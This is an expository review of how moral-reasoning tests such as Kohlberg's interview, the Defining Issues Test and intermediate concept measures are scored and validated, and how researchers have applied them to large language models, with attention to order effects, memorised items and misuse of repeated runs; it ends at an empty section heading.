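*The moral justification scale* has objective scoring, yet its retest correlations are well below those for Kohlberg's interview, so removing the scorer does not guarantee stable scores. Respondents may change their minds between tests, and six vignettes may be too few to average out their reactions to particular stories.

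### What agreement between scorers leaves open

Carlin's raters reached 91 per cent agreement only after an hour's discussion of why their first marks had differed. Training like this gets raters to apply the same rule, but it doesn't ensure that the rule is a good one. For example, if the raters had been unsure whether a student who writes "this is probably illegal" has used a professional guideline, settling on either answer would have raised their agreement.

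The same is true of Kohlberg's scorers. If they are trained to treat concern for a relationship as a sign of Stage 3, they will agree about such answers even if the rule is unfair to some respondents. Rest and colleagues expect a good measure to be reliable, but they also expect other things, such as a relation to behaviour, that need evidence from outside the scoring process.

A computer can score an Intermediate Concept Measure (ICM) from an expert key, so two scorers need never differ about a respondent's total, but this can hide disagreement among the experts who wrote the key. In Arthur and Walker's army test, all three panels gave the same label to only 79 per cent of the options. Respondents make twelve choices for each dilemma, so two or three of those choices could easily be options that the panels disagreed about. Under the simplified ICM formula, changing one label from acceptable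 to neutral lowers the score for that dilemma by about 8 points. A respondent who loses those points may have agreed with the experts who were outvoted.

### Is stage scoring a kind of concept matching?

The criterion judgments in Kohlberg's manual contain many concepts, so a stage score may just be a concept score expressed as a stage number.

In principle, the stage does not depend on which concept a respondent uses, but a count by Wark suggests that in practice it sometimes does. She found that 47 per cent of the criterion judgments that appeal to seeking reward or avoiding punishment were at Stage 2, one was between Stages 2 and 3, one was at Stage 3 and none was higher. A respondent who relied only on such reasons could not score above Stage 3, however well he organised them.

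A defender of Kohlberg could say that this is as it should be, because someone who understands punishment from society's perspective will talk about deterrence or fairness, and the scorer will score the argument under a different part of the manual. That may well be true, but then this particular concept is strong evidence of the stage, which makes it harder to claim that scorers look past content.

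Rest was more willing than Kohlberg to use the content of people's reasoning to assign stages. Elm and Weber explain in *Measuring Moral Judgment* that he placed people who think of cooperation as a matter between two individuals at a different stage from people who think of it as a network of institutions. They say that Kohlberg would see only a difference in content here. This seems too strong, since the move from personal relationships to society as a whole is much of what separates Kohlberg's own Stages 3 and 4.

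Their example of a concern about law shows how uncertain the matching can be. They place worry about going to jail at Stage 2, but in Crain's account of Kohlberg, people at Stage 1 object to theft because thieves go to jail. Both placements are defensible, because a child might see jail as proof that stealing is wrong or as a risk to weigh against the benefit. The scorer needs to know which view the child holds and can't tell from the word "jail" alone.

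### Hierarchical complexity

Theo Dawson wanted a way to score stages without matching concepts. In her study in the Jean Piaget Society's *Genetic Epistemologist*, she objects that researchers have built a separate measure for each subject (morality, education, the good life) and have no satisfactory way to compare the measures. She adds that one person's answer can contain concepts associated with several stages, and that a manual based on an unrepresentative group may be biased against other cultures or one sex. Kohlberg's manual, for example, came from interviews with American boys.

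Her alternative uses a theory developed by Michael Commons and his colleagues. Hierarchical complexity is the order of abstraction and logical organisation of an argument, scored without regard to its subject. An action belongs to a higher order if it organises actions of the order below in a way that is not arbitrary and that those actions could not achieve alone. The theory has fifteen orders, starting with the simplest responses of an infant. Six of them correspond roughly to Kohlberg's stages:

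| Order | Kohlberg's stage | Invented remark |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1 | "He said he would." |
| Concrete | 2 | "He said he'd help her if she helped him, and she did." |
| Abstract | 2/3 | "Trust is important." |
| Formal | 3 | "If you break your promises, you lose people's trust." |
| Systematic | 4 | "How far a promise binds you depends on what both sides understood, what the law requires and who else relies on it." |
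| Metasystematic | 5 | "Contracts and friendships have different rules about promises, but we can judge both by whether they respect everyone involved." |

The scorer judges how abstract the ideas in a remark are and how the speaker connects them. "Trust", for example, is an abstraction that summarises many concrete experiences of people doing what they said. In the formal remark, one abstraction leads to another, while in the systematic remark, one thing depends on several others. The scorer needs both judgements because the same logical patterns recur at different levels of abstraction. A young child can also say that one thing leads to another, but about concrete things.

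Since the subject does not matter, "If you raise prices, you lose customers' loyalty" would probably score as formal too. A cold-blooded argument for letting Heinz's wife die could score as systematic, so a high score is not a sign of moral insight. Dawson sees an advantage in scoring every subject the same way, because researchers can compare how a person reasons about morality and about science.

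Kohlberg thought this left out what he wanted to measure. In his view, moral reasoning has its own structures, which are related to logical thinking and perspective-taking but distinct from both. A good engineer, for example, may never have learned to see a quarrel from the other side. On this view, only a measure designed for moral reasoning can detect moral development, and scorers have to consider moral content because the structure is made up of moral ideas.

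### Eight scorers thinking aloud

Dawson tested how much the difference matters by interviewing eight expert scorers as they worked. Six used hierarchical complexity. The other two had studied with Kohlberg and used his system, along with a related one by Cheryl Armon for scoring ideas about the good life. Dawson gave them 42 interview passages, including answers about Heinz, about Joe and his father, and about the value of education. Three scorers finished them all, and the others scored between 18 and 40. Dawson asked what they noticed first, which words mattered, and why they had not chosen the stage above or below.

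The scorers gave a passage about Heinz nearly the same score, though their criteria varied a great deal. One of the Kohlberg-trained scorers placed it below Stage 4 because the speaker discussed character rather than what was right. The other looked at whether the reasoning was conventional. Two of the complexity scorers concentrated on the logical organisation of the argument, and a third considered the speaker's social perspective. Everyone chose the formal order except one complexity scorer, who placed the passage between formal and systematic.

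Dawson sorted the criteria into three layers. The outer layer is conceptual content, such as whether a particular idea is present. The middle layer is surface structure, such as social perspective. The core is the order of abstraction and the logic. She argues that the layers are connected, so scorers who look at different layers are usually responding to the same core.

The complexity scorers also considered content. One of them read a speaker's remark that education makes life "richer" and at first took it to mean money, a concrete idea. When she saw that the speaker connected it with an open mind, she decided that "richer" was an abstraction and that the argument was formal. She then checked whether the speaker had taken any perspective other than his own. So even without a list of concepts, scorers need to understand the concepts a speaker uses. Dawson also noticed that some of the most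 experienced scorers grew a little "lazy" about analysing the logic and relied on features they had come to associate with particular stages.

When Dawson paired each Kohlberg-trained scorer with each complexity scorer, the pairs agreed within one full order 97.6 per cent of the time on average. (The abstract of her article describes this as agreement between the two groups' mean scores.) A full order is a generous tolerance:

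| Scorers compared | Within one order | Within half an order |
|---|---|---|
| Two complexity scorers | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| The two Kohlberg-trained scorers | 100% | 88.2% |
| One from each group | 97.6% | 71.4% |

If scores one order apart count as agreement, Stage 4 agrees with Stage 5, although one is conventional reasoning and the other post-conventional. A scorer who rated every passage formal without reading it would agree with anyone who chose abstract, formal or systematic. The half-order figures are more informative and show slightly more disagreement between the groups than within them.

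Two features of the study probably raised the agreement further. Dawson acknowledges that the interviewer's questions may sometimes have influenced the scores. Also, the Kohlberg-trained scorers had helped to develop the systems they used, and they worked from the underlying principles instead of the manual. The study therefore does not show how closely the scores would agree if an ordinary scorer compared the passages with criterion judgments one by one.

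The complexity scorers gave the higher average score on 57.1 per cent of the passages and the lower on 19.0 per cent. The article's discussion states the opposite, probably by mistake, since it then argues that Kohlberg's system requires evidence of moral content as well as complexity. That requirement should make scores under Kohlberg's system lower.

### A correlation of 0.92

Dawson and two colleagues also compared the systems on 378 moral judgment interviews with people aged 5 to 86. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between the scores was 0.92, so the two sets of scores share about 85 per cent of their variation (0.92 squared). Dawson concludes that both systems mainly measure hierarchical complexity, and that the remaining variation is too small to support Kohlberg's claim that moral reasoning has a structure of its own.

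The correction needs some explanation. Every score contains some error, because respondents have bad days and scorers make mistakes. Errors in one measure are usually unrelated to errors in the other, so they make the correlation lower than it would be with perfect measures. The standard correction estimates what the perfect measures would show:

> Corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

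Choi, Han and colleagues, in *Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas*, compared a short form of the Defining Issues Test (DIT) with the original. The correlation between the two was 0.71, or 0.87 when corrected for measurement error, which implies that the tests had an average reliability of about 0.82.

Dawson's team used a statistical model instead of this formula, but for the same purpose. If Kohlberg's scores had a reliability of 0.85 and the complexity scores 0.90, a corrected correlation of 0.92 would correspond to an observed one of about 0.80. The corrected correlation is the right one for deciding whether two systems measure the same property, while the observed one better indicates how well a person's score in one system predicts their score in the other. If researchers underestimate the reliabilities, the corrected correlation will be too high and can even exceed 1.

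The range of ages matters more. Any two measures that distinguish small children from adults will be highly correlated in a sample that includes both, even if they measure different things. Height and vocabulary, for example, are closely correlated among people between 5 and 18 because both increase as children grow up. If the correlation of 0.92 holds across the whole sample, and the adults' complexity scores are half as spread out as everyone's, the usual correction for range restriction gives a correlation of about 0.76 among the adults. The shared variation would fall from 85 per cent to 58, and much of the rest could reflect something specifically moral.

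Both scores also came from the same transcripts. A talkative respondent gives scorers using either system more evidence of complex thinking. A stricter test would score one interview for moral stage and a different one for complexity. Dawson did this in another study, using an interview about education for the complexity scores, and the corrected correlations between the systems were still between 0.90 and 0.97. This is stronger evidence for her view, although a wide range of ages would inflate these correlations too.

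Agreement was weaker at the bottom of the scale. Dawson and another colleague compared the systems on 637 interviews. The two systems' scores were within half an order of each other 84 to 89 per cent of the time from the formal order upwards, but only 50 to 61 per cent of the time at the concrete and abstract orders. The researchers also scored Kohlberg's criterion judgments for complexity, as if each were a respondent's answer. About a quarter of the judgments at each of Stages 1 and 2 scored one order higher than expected.

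They blame Kohlberg's definitions of the lower stages, citing as further evidence that people with an average score at Stage 1 or 2 had more widely scattered scores within the interview than people at higher stages. This fits Dawson's suspicion that even the youngest boys whose interviews the manual was based on were too advanced to illustrate those stages. The problem hardly matters for most research on adults, but it could matter a great deal for research on children.

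In these comparisons, scorers who never consult a list of moral concepts put people in nearly the same order as Kohlberg's scorers do, so stage scoring is not arbitrary concept matching. Kohlberg's scorers may still use concepts as a shortcut. People usually acquire abstract concepts along with the reasoning that uses them, so a scorer who took this shortcut would be right most of the time. It would fail for respondents who had picked up the concepts without the reasoning, and agreement between scoring systems on ordinary respondents cannot show how often scorers use it.

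### The DIT and the ICM in the same people

The theory behind the ICM treats general schemas and intermediate concepts as different levels of moral thinking. It therefore does not predict that people with high stage scores will also have high concept scores, which we would expect if both scores measured the same thing.

Choi and colleagues describe the correlation between DIT and ICM scores as at least moderate, based on the study of adolescents by Thoma, Derryberry and Crowson. Researchers often call a correlation moderate if it is between about 0.3 and 0.5, so one score accounts for 9 to 25 per cent of the variation in the other. With a correlation of 0.4, about 63 per cent of people who score above average on the DIT would also do so on the ICM, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated.

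Measurement error alone cannot explain why the correlation isn't higher. If the correlation were 0.4 and the two tests had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, correcting for measurement error would raise it only to 0.53, far below the 0.87 between the two forms of the DIT. A moderate correlation therefore supports the idea that the tests measure related but different abilities. A school can't rely on the DIT to find out whether its students can apply the concept of confidentiality.

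Choi and colleagues suggest that the correlation may also show that the DIT is valid outside its own hypothetical dilemmas. The ICM's stories are more realistic, but both are recognition tests in which respondents choose from prepared options, so careful reading, patience and familiarity with multiple-choice tests would raise scores on both. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a relation between DIT scores and what people do at work would be better evidence.

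### Gilligan's objection

If Gilligan's objection to Kohlberg is right, scorers could agree perfectly and still score women unfairly. She argued that women tend to think about moral problems in terms of care, that Kohlberg's system places such thinking at Stage 3, and that women therefore score lower than men, whose justice-based arguments reach Stage 4 or higher. Early results seemed to fit her argument. *An analysis of adolescent male and female responses to Kohlberg's moral interview* (1996), a dissertation on two editions of the scoring manual, reports that researchers spent almost twenty years asking why women tended to score at Stage 3 and men at Stage 4.

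It is easy to see how the scoring might have this effect. Here is an invented answer about Heinz:

> She is frightened and he is the person she depends on. Nobody should be left to die alone because the people who love them are poor, and a town that lets this happen has abandoned her too.

A scorer who notices the love and the dependence might choose Stage 3, as one of Dawson's scorers did with a passage whose central concern was care. But the second sentence applies to everybody and criticises the town's existing arrangements, which points to a higher stage.

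The claim that women score lower has not held up. Lawrence Walker (1984), in *Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning*, combined the results of studies that used Kohlberg's stages and found no significant difference overall. In the few samples where men scored higher, they often had more education or better jobs. Wark reports that Walker's reviews, including one from 1991, found no unqualified difference between the sexes.

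The claim that women favour care has a little more support. Jaffee and Hyde (2000), in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, found that women used care reasoning somewhat more than men (an effect size of 0.28), and that men used justice reasoning slightly more than women (0.19). An effect size of 0.28 means that the average woman would use more care reasoning than about 61 per cent of men, which is a real difference but far too small to show that women and men have separate ways of thinking.

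Part of the difference between women's and men's moral judgments may come from the problems they choose to talk about. In an earlier study by Wark and Dennis Krebs, women made more care-based judgments than men about personal conflicts. But five times as many women as men had described a conflict about helping someone or being loyal, and twice as many men as women had described one about wrongdoing or temptation. Once the researchers took the type of conflict into account, the difference disappeared.

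Wark's later study dealt with this by asking all 80 students for the same four types. Each student described a friend or relative's wrongdoing, a temptation, a conflict of loyalties and a request for help, and also answered Kohlberg's two dilemmas. Scorers gave every answer both a stage and a care percentage, from 0 for judgments based only on justice to 100 for judgments based only on care. Men and women did not differ overall on either score. The type of dilemma made a large difference to both:

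| Type of dilemma | Mainly care or justice | Usual stage |
|---|---|---|
| Kohlberg's dilemmas | Justice | 3 or 3/4 |
| Helping and loyalty | Care | 3 |
| Wrongdoing and temptation | Justice | 2 or 2/3 |

The conflicts about wrongdoing and temptation had the lowest scores, which we would not expect if Kohlberg's system simply rewarded justice and penalised care. Wark attributes these low scores to the students' concern with rewards, punishments and consequences for themselves. The care-based answers do cluster at Stage 3, as Gilligan said they would, but this may be because conflicts about friends in trouble give people little reason to think about the structure of society, whatever their orientation.

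Wark also asked the students how important it was to them to be a caring person and a just person. She found no consistent tendency for those who valued caring more to score lower, as they should have if the system penalised care. Students who valued being just scored slightly higher (correlations of 0.21 to 0.28 on most of the dilemmas), but when she analysed men and women separately, the relation was significant only for the men.

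Sex differences may remain in some situations. In one of Wark's smaller studies, 15 women and 15 men considered whether to obey their parents' house rules or move out, and the women made more care-based judgments. There was no significant difference on the other dilemmas. Gilligan traces the two orientations to children's early relationships with their parents, so her theory might predict a difference on this dilemma, but one dilemma and 30 students are weak evidence.

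Choi and colleagues checked individual items on the short form of the DIT for bias by comparing men and women with similar overall scores. They found no item that favoured either sex, but their sample had 271 women and only 81 men, so they could have missed small differences. Because the method matches people by their overall scores, it also would not detect a bias that affected every item equally.

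None of this shows whether stage scoring undervalues care. If people who rely more on care scored lower, with a correlation of −0.3, a sex difference of 0.28 in care reasoning would produce a difference of only about 0.08 in stage scores. A study would need roughly 2,500 people of each sex to have a good chance of detecting it. The scoring could therefore be noticeably unfair to people who reason in terms of care, including men, without producing a visible difference between men and women.

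A direct test would compare arguments rather than people. Dawson and her colleague have already scored 219 of Kohlberg's criterion judgments for complexity. A researcher could sort those judgments into care and justice and check whether an argument about care has to be more complex than one about justice to earn the same stage.

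## Moral questionnaires given to AI systems

Multiple-choice tests are easy to give to a large language model (LLM). A researcher puts a dilemma and its items into a prompt, which is the text the model responds to, asks for ratings and rankings, and can add up the points with a short program. Researchers have given models the DIT this way since at least 2023, and some have also tried an ICM or Lind's Moral Competence Test. Several models have matched or beaten the usual scores of graduate students on the DIT, but there are good reasons to doubt that the scores mean the same thing for a model as for a student.

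### The first DIT scores

In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested seven models on five of the six original DIT dilemmas and four new ones. They left out the original dilemma about a doctor and a suffering patient because most of the models would not answer it. They wrote new dilemmas partly so that the models could not have seen them in training. In one, Timmy, a software engineer, finds a bug that endangers customers' privacy, but fixing it would mean missing his best friend's wedding. In another, Rajesh, a teacher, considers hiding that he eats meat so that he can rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood.

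Models sometimes choose an option because of its position in a list. Tanmay and colleagues therefore used eight orders of the twelve statements and all six orders of the three possible decisions, which made 48 prompts for each dilemma. They also minimized the randomness in the models' word choices by setting the temperature to zero, so most of the variation between the 48 answers should come from the order.

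They compared the P scores with a random baseline. If three of the twelve statements are post-conventional, a respondent who ranks statements at random will earn a quarter of the points on average, a P score of 25. If four are post-conventional, the baseline is 33.3. One model, PaLM-2, did not answer the dilemma about an escaped prisoner, so the fairest comparison uses the other eight dilemmas.

| Model | P score over eight dilemmas |
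|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.8 |
| ChatGPT (December 2022) | 56.4 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 52.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 52.2 |
| ChatGPT (July 2023) | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | 31.2 |
| Random ranking | 31.3 |

GPT-4 averaged 55.7 with the prisoner dilemma included. Tanmay and colleagues gave human averages of 40 to 46 for college students and adults in general, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. They concluded that only GPT-4 reasoned at the post-conventional level.

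A single average hides how much these results vary between dilemmas. Tanmay and colleagues say that no model beat the random baseline on two of the original dilemmas, one about whether to report the prisoner, who has since led an exemplary life, and one about hiring a member of a minority in a prejudiced community, although GPT-4's two averages imply that it scored about 31 on the prisoner dilemma, slightly above the baseline of 25. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on a dilemma about a student newspaper and poorly on the one about Rajesh. People's reasoning also varies between dilemmas, but it would be odd to say that someone has reached the post-conventional level if they rank items almost at random in one story.

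Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, translated the nine dilemmas into Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, and native speakers checked the translations. GPT-4's scores varied least between languages. Scores in Hindi and Swahili were substantially lower than in the other languages, and ChatGPT did no better than chance in Hindi. The researchers report the same result for Llama 2-Chat, but they write in their methods section that they left Hindi out of their experiments with that model.

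The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes these results as consistent with models matching the form of a good answer instead of reasoning from principles. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the models may not have understood the stories in Hindi and Swahili, because they had probably seen much less text in those languages. A graduate student who took the DIT in a language she could barely read would also score near the baseline. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the models factual questions about each story in each language.

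Newer models do not always score higher. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports scores of 35 in English and 29 in Chinese for DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. GPT-4 had scored 55.7 and 49.4. The paper interprets R1's scores as moral reasoning between self-preservation and social convention. But on dilemmas like those of Tanmay and colleagues, random ranking scores about 30, so a model that ranks items without regard to their stage could also score 29. The paper's interpretation would need support from the scores for the lower stages.

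### Ten runs on each of four chatbots

Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave the DIT-2 to each of four chatbots ten times in the last week of August 2025. Each run took 15 prompts, because the researchers asked for the decision, the ratings and the rankings separately for each of the five stories. The table gives the average scores, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

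| Chatbot | Personal Interest | Maintaining Norms | P score | N2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 (1.1) | 16.4 (1.5) | 63.0 (1.4) | 65.8 (1.5) |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 (2.5) | 20.0 (2.0) | 57.6 (1.1) | 58.7 (2.2) |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 (3.3) | 21.8 (3.4) | 59.4 (2.9) | 57.9 (1.5) |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 (1.3) | 21.4 (2.1) | 63.8 (1.3) | 64.3 (2.0) |

Every run produced the same type, a consolidated preference for the Postconventional schema. Each chatbot's first three scores add up to 100, which implies that none ever put a meaningless item in its top four.

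Claude 4 and ChatGPT 5 had significantly higher P and N2 scores than the other two. Claude 4.1 therefore scored lower than the version it replaced, and Han and Chua suggest that more frequent alignment adjustments may have been responsible. This is a guess, since DIT scores don't show how a company trained a model. Claude 4 and Claude 4.1 are different models, so the drop is not an example of the regression within a person that Kohlberg thought hardly ever happened. The study also can't support Han and Chua's conclusion that the chatbots show developmental patterns like those of people, because it didn't follow any of them over time.

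Some of the article's claims also appear inconsistent with its figures. It says that ChatGPT 5 scored higher than both versions of Claude on Personal Interest, but its table shows a lower score. It calls Claude 4 the most consistent chatbot, although the P scores of Claude 4.1 and ChatGPT 5 varied less.

The standard deviations are puzzling too. A complete DIT-2 has 50 ranking points, so every P score should be an even number. For Claude 4.1, Han and Chua report a mean of 57.60 and a standard deviation of 1.14, which no ten whole numbers can produce, although five can (56, 57, 58, 58 and 59). The standard deviations may come from fewer than ten runs, or the researchers may have scored the test in an unusual way. The average scores may still be right, but it would be unwise to rely on the significance tests.

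### The DIT and an ICM on the same systems

*Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas*, a preprint, gives results for seven systems on both the DIT-2 and a version of the ICM for educational leaders.

| System | P score | N2 score | ICM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 71.10 | 0.86 |
| Gemini Advanced | 64 | 60.31 | 0.90 |
| Gemini | 58 | 52.11 | 0.86 |
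| Grok Premium Plus | 48 | 47.98 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 44 | 55.07 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 44 | 46.53 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 18 | 36.20 | 0.32 |

The P scores and ICM scores put the systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. The correlation between the two tests is only moderate in people, but seven systems are too few to conclude that models use one general ability for both. A correlation of 0.83 in such a small sample is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1, and five of the seven systems are versions of ChatGPT or Gemini.

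Including ChatGPT-3.5, which came last on both tests, also raises the correlation, which is 0.72 without it. A wide range of ability among systems can make scores on two different tests correlate, just as a wide range of ages can in people.

Grok is the main exception, with the fourth-highest P score but the sixth-highest ICM score. Its 4-point lead over ChatGPT-4 on the DIT amounts to two ranking points out of 50, which could result from moving one post-conventional item from third place to first in a single story. The gap of 0.17 on the ICM is larger and seems more worth investigating, though it could still be due to chance in a single run.

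Each system appears to have taken the DIT-2 only once. All seven P scores are even numbers, as they would be after a single complete run. If each score were the average of two runs, we would expect about half to be odd.

### A lower result on the Moral Competence Test

Bajpai, Sameer and Fatima (2025) compared people with ChatGPT and other chatbots on the Moral Competence Test, and the people consistently scored higher. This finding is compatible with the DIT results, because a model that ranks principled items first may still reject every argument against its decision, which would lower its C-score.

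A model that rated the 24 arguments at random would get a C-score of about 22 on average (100 × 5/23), because its average ratings for the six stages would differ by chance. Since average human scores are rarely above 30, a score in the low twenties is very weak evidence of moral competence. A researcher can check a particular score by shuffling the model's ratings among the arguments many times and counting how often the shuffled ratings score at least as high.

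Bajpai and colleagues also used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which measures how much weight people give to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The chatbots gave more weight to harm and fairness than to the other three. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the proportions in which these values appear in their training data, and that alignment training may amplify some of them.

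### What could go wrong, and how to detect it

People can also learn the answers to a test or choose an item for its style. But a model may have read far more about the test than any student, and a researcher can give it the test a thousand times in an afternoon. The table lists the main problems, the tests each one affects, and a control for each.

| Problem | Affects | Control | Sign of trouble |
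|---|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the items | DIT and ICM | Change one decisive fact in a known story, or write new stories | The answer stays the same when it should change, or scores fall on new stories |
| The model has learned which style earns points | Mainly the DIT | Express low-stage reasons in lofty language and high-stage reasons in plain language | The ranking follows the language |
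| The model has learned the expert key | ICM | Have a new panel label new cases after the model's training has ended | Agreement with the experts drops |
| Order, labels or wording affect the answer | DIT and ICM | Put every item in every position; change the labels; reverse the scale | The score changes |
| Researchers treat runs as people | DIT and ICM | Report variation between stories, prompts and runs separately | Differences disappear with new stories or prompts |
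| Human norms do not apply | DIT and ICM | Give people the same version, and check what else the models' scores predict | The same score goes with different abilities or behaviour |

### Items and answers in the training data

Textbooks and websites have discussed the Heinz dilemma for decades, usually describing the answers that Kohlberg placed highest. The DIT is less widely available because researchers have to buy it, as Tanmay and colleagues did, but its material also appears in other research. For example, *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), which presents a multilingual collection of moral dilemmas, prints 16 starting scenarios drawn from Kohlberg's interview, the DIT and the Moral Competence Test.

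New dilemmas are a good control for memorised items. In the 2023 study, the models did badly on two of the original dilemmas but most did well on the new one about Timmy, which is hard to explain if they were just recalling the DIT. However, the researchers wrote the new statements to fit Kohlberg's stages, so a model that had learned what post-conventional statements usually sound like could still pick out the post-conventional ones.

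It may help to change a familiar item's meaning while keeping nearly all its words. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) did this with 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which the researchers changed to "to shave him". In another, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, which the researchers changed to buying food for their children. People's average rating of the behaviour fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while the GPT model's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

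The model may have memorised the original item, or it may have responded to the words about paying debts and not to those about the hungry children. Either would be a serious weakness, because one phrase can change an item's stage. The DIT's meaningless items catch only part of this problem, so a stricter test might include an invented item that sounds philosophical but is close to Stage 2, such as "Does the reciprocal structure of human cooperation entitle a man to favour whatever advances his own interests?"

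An ICM is vulnerable in another way because its score measures agreement with experts. A model's training data might include the scoring key. More probably, it includes the professional codes and textbooks that the experts learned from. Using these sources isn't cheating, since students learn from them too, but it leaves open whether the model can apply a concept or has only learned what the profession usually decides in such cases.

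A researcher could test this by changing the pharmacy case about Celine and Charlie so that Charlie's doctor examined him that morning and prescribed the spray, instead of Charlie writing his own prescription. Most of the reasons for hesitation would disappear. If the model still advised Celine to send Charlie to his doctor, it would probably be responding to the type of case instead of the facts.

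### Order, labels and wording

Tanmay and colleagues found an extreme case of sensitivity to order. GPT-3 often chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content. Its P score would have been 100 if the post-conventional statements had been in those positions, and 0 if other statements had been there. Averaging over several orders brought its score close to the random baseline, which is appropriate for choices based on position.

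Eight orders are much better than one, but putting each of the twelve statements in every position takes at least twelve orders. Combining these with the six orders of the decisions would require 72 prompts per dilemma, which a computer can easily send. The actions and reasons in an ICM both need to be reordered in the same way.

Even the labels on the answer options can affect a model's choices. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated an earlier study in which models decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. The earlier study had labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg used "(A)" and "(B)" instead, the models' choices changed, and preferences often reversed. Swapping the labels between the two scenarios also made a notable difference.

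Oh and Demberg found that the original study had distributed the characters unevenly between the labels. A model that tended to choose Case 1 could therefore appear to prefer saving one kind of person. When the scenarios were balanced, some models had no significant preference on several dimensions. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". The models did much better when there was no real dilemma, so they were not simply failing to read the prompt.

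The experiment did not use the DIT or an ICM, and newer models may be less sensitive to labels. But both tests use lists of options, and a study that keeps the list in one order cannot rule the problem out. Han and Chua used the same prompts in every run, so their standard deviations do not measure the effect of order.

Rating scales have a similar problem. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports that a model's scores can differ when 1 means "high" instead of "low", even after the researchers convert the answers back to the original scale. They average the scores from the two versions but do not claim that the average is closer to the truth. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also reverses the options, uses alternative forms of the questions, and makes small changes to the ends of sentences.

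This kind of effect could also influence the decision at the start of each DIT story. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models, unlike people, were systematically biased towards one of the words "yes" and "no". A researcher who asks whether Heinz should steal the drug could also ask whether he should refrain from stealing it, and check whether the two answers are consistent.

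### Why ten runs are not ten respondents

The standard deviation in a study of people measures how much they differ from one another, while in repeated runs of the same prompt it measures how much one model's answers vary by chance. Ten runs of Claude 4 are more like one person taking the test ten times with no memory of the earlier attempts, so Han and Chua's forty runs represent four respondents.

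Confusing variation between runs with variation between people can make a small difference look very large. Claude 4 scored 5.4 points higher than Claude 4.1, or less than three ranking points out of 50. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation between runs gives an effect size of about 4.2, roughly five times the effect size for four years of college. The effect size is large only because the runs were so similar, so it doesn't show that the two versions of Claude are further apart than first-year and final-year students.

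A significant difference between two sets of runs is evidence that the two chatbots would keep getting different average scores on exactly the same prompts. It does not show that the difference would remain with a new order of items or five new stories, and more runs with the same prompts cannot show this either.

The variation between runs in a single study can greatly understate the uncertainty in a chatbot's score, as it does for ChatGPT-4o. Han and Chua's runs averaged 59.4 with a standard deviation of 2.9, while the preprint on seven systems reports a P score of 44 for the same five stories. That is more than five standard deviations below Han and Chua's average, which would be practically impossible if their runs covered the full range of the chatbot's likely scores. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies, or the researchers may have worded their prompts differently.

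With some models, researchers can measure the part due to chance without repeated runs, by obtaining the probability of each possible answer directly, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) did. This is more precise than counting the answers in ten runs, but it gives the probabilities for one prompt only, so researchers would still have to vary the stories and the wording.

### Comparing models with graduate students

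Whether a model reasons like a graduate student depends on which graduate students it is compared with. Tanmay and colleagues give a range of 53 to 63 for graduate students' P scores, and the preprint gives 38.5 to 42.3. The preprint's score of 44 for ChatGPT-4 is therefore above the graduate level by its own range, but typical of college students by Tanmay and colleagues' figures. The two ranges may come from different versions of the test, different decades or different kinds of student.

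The tests also differed. GPT-4's 55.7 is an average over five of the original dilemmas and four new ones by Tanmay and colleagues, which had no human norms. They also left out a dilemma that most models refused to answer, but no dilemma was left out for the people whose scores make up the norms. Leaving out a dilemma because a model refused it can change a score noticeably. GPT-4's average rose by about three points when the prisoner dilemma, which PaLM-2 did not answer, was dropped.

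The comparison is even harder for the ICM, because each version has its own cases and scoring key. Gemini Advanced's 0.90 on the version for educational leaders looks better than the British officers' 65 per cent on the army version, but the officers might have scored 90 per cent on questions about schools. To tell whether 0.90 is a high score, we would need scores from educational leaders who took the same version.

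It is also somewhat unclear whose moral reasoning the score measures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a problem it calls LLM pluralism, in which a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* cites 2023 work in which models adapted their moral justifications to the political identity mentioned in the prompt. Emler's respondents could also adapt their answers, but he could compare the answers they gave as political radicals with the ones they gave for themselves. Even when the prompt assigns no identity, a model's answers may reflect the role its developers trained it to play, so researchers should at least report how much its score changes when the prompt assigns a different role.

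Even if people and models answered the same items in the same week, the same score could mean different things for each. A student with a P score of 55 probably understands moral arguments fairly well, because Rest's group found that people with higher P scores tend to understand such arguments better. We can't assume this of a model with the same score. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* includes a useful check, which is whether models' scores on theoretically related tests correlate. For the DIT, a researcher could test whether models with higher scores are also better at explaining a post-conventional argument in their own words, or at noticing when someone has subtly changed it.

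## Stage scoring of text written by AI systems

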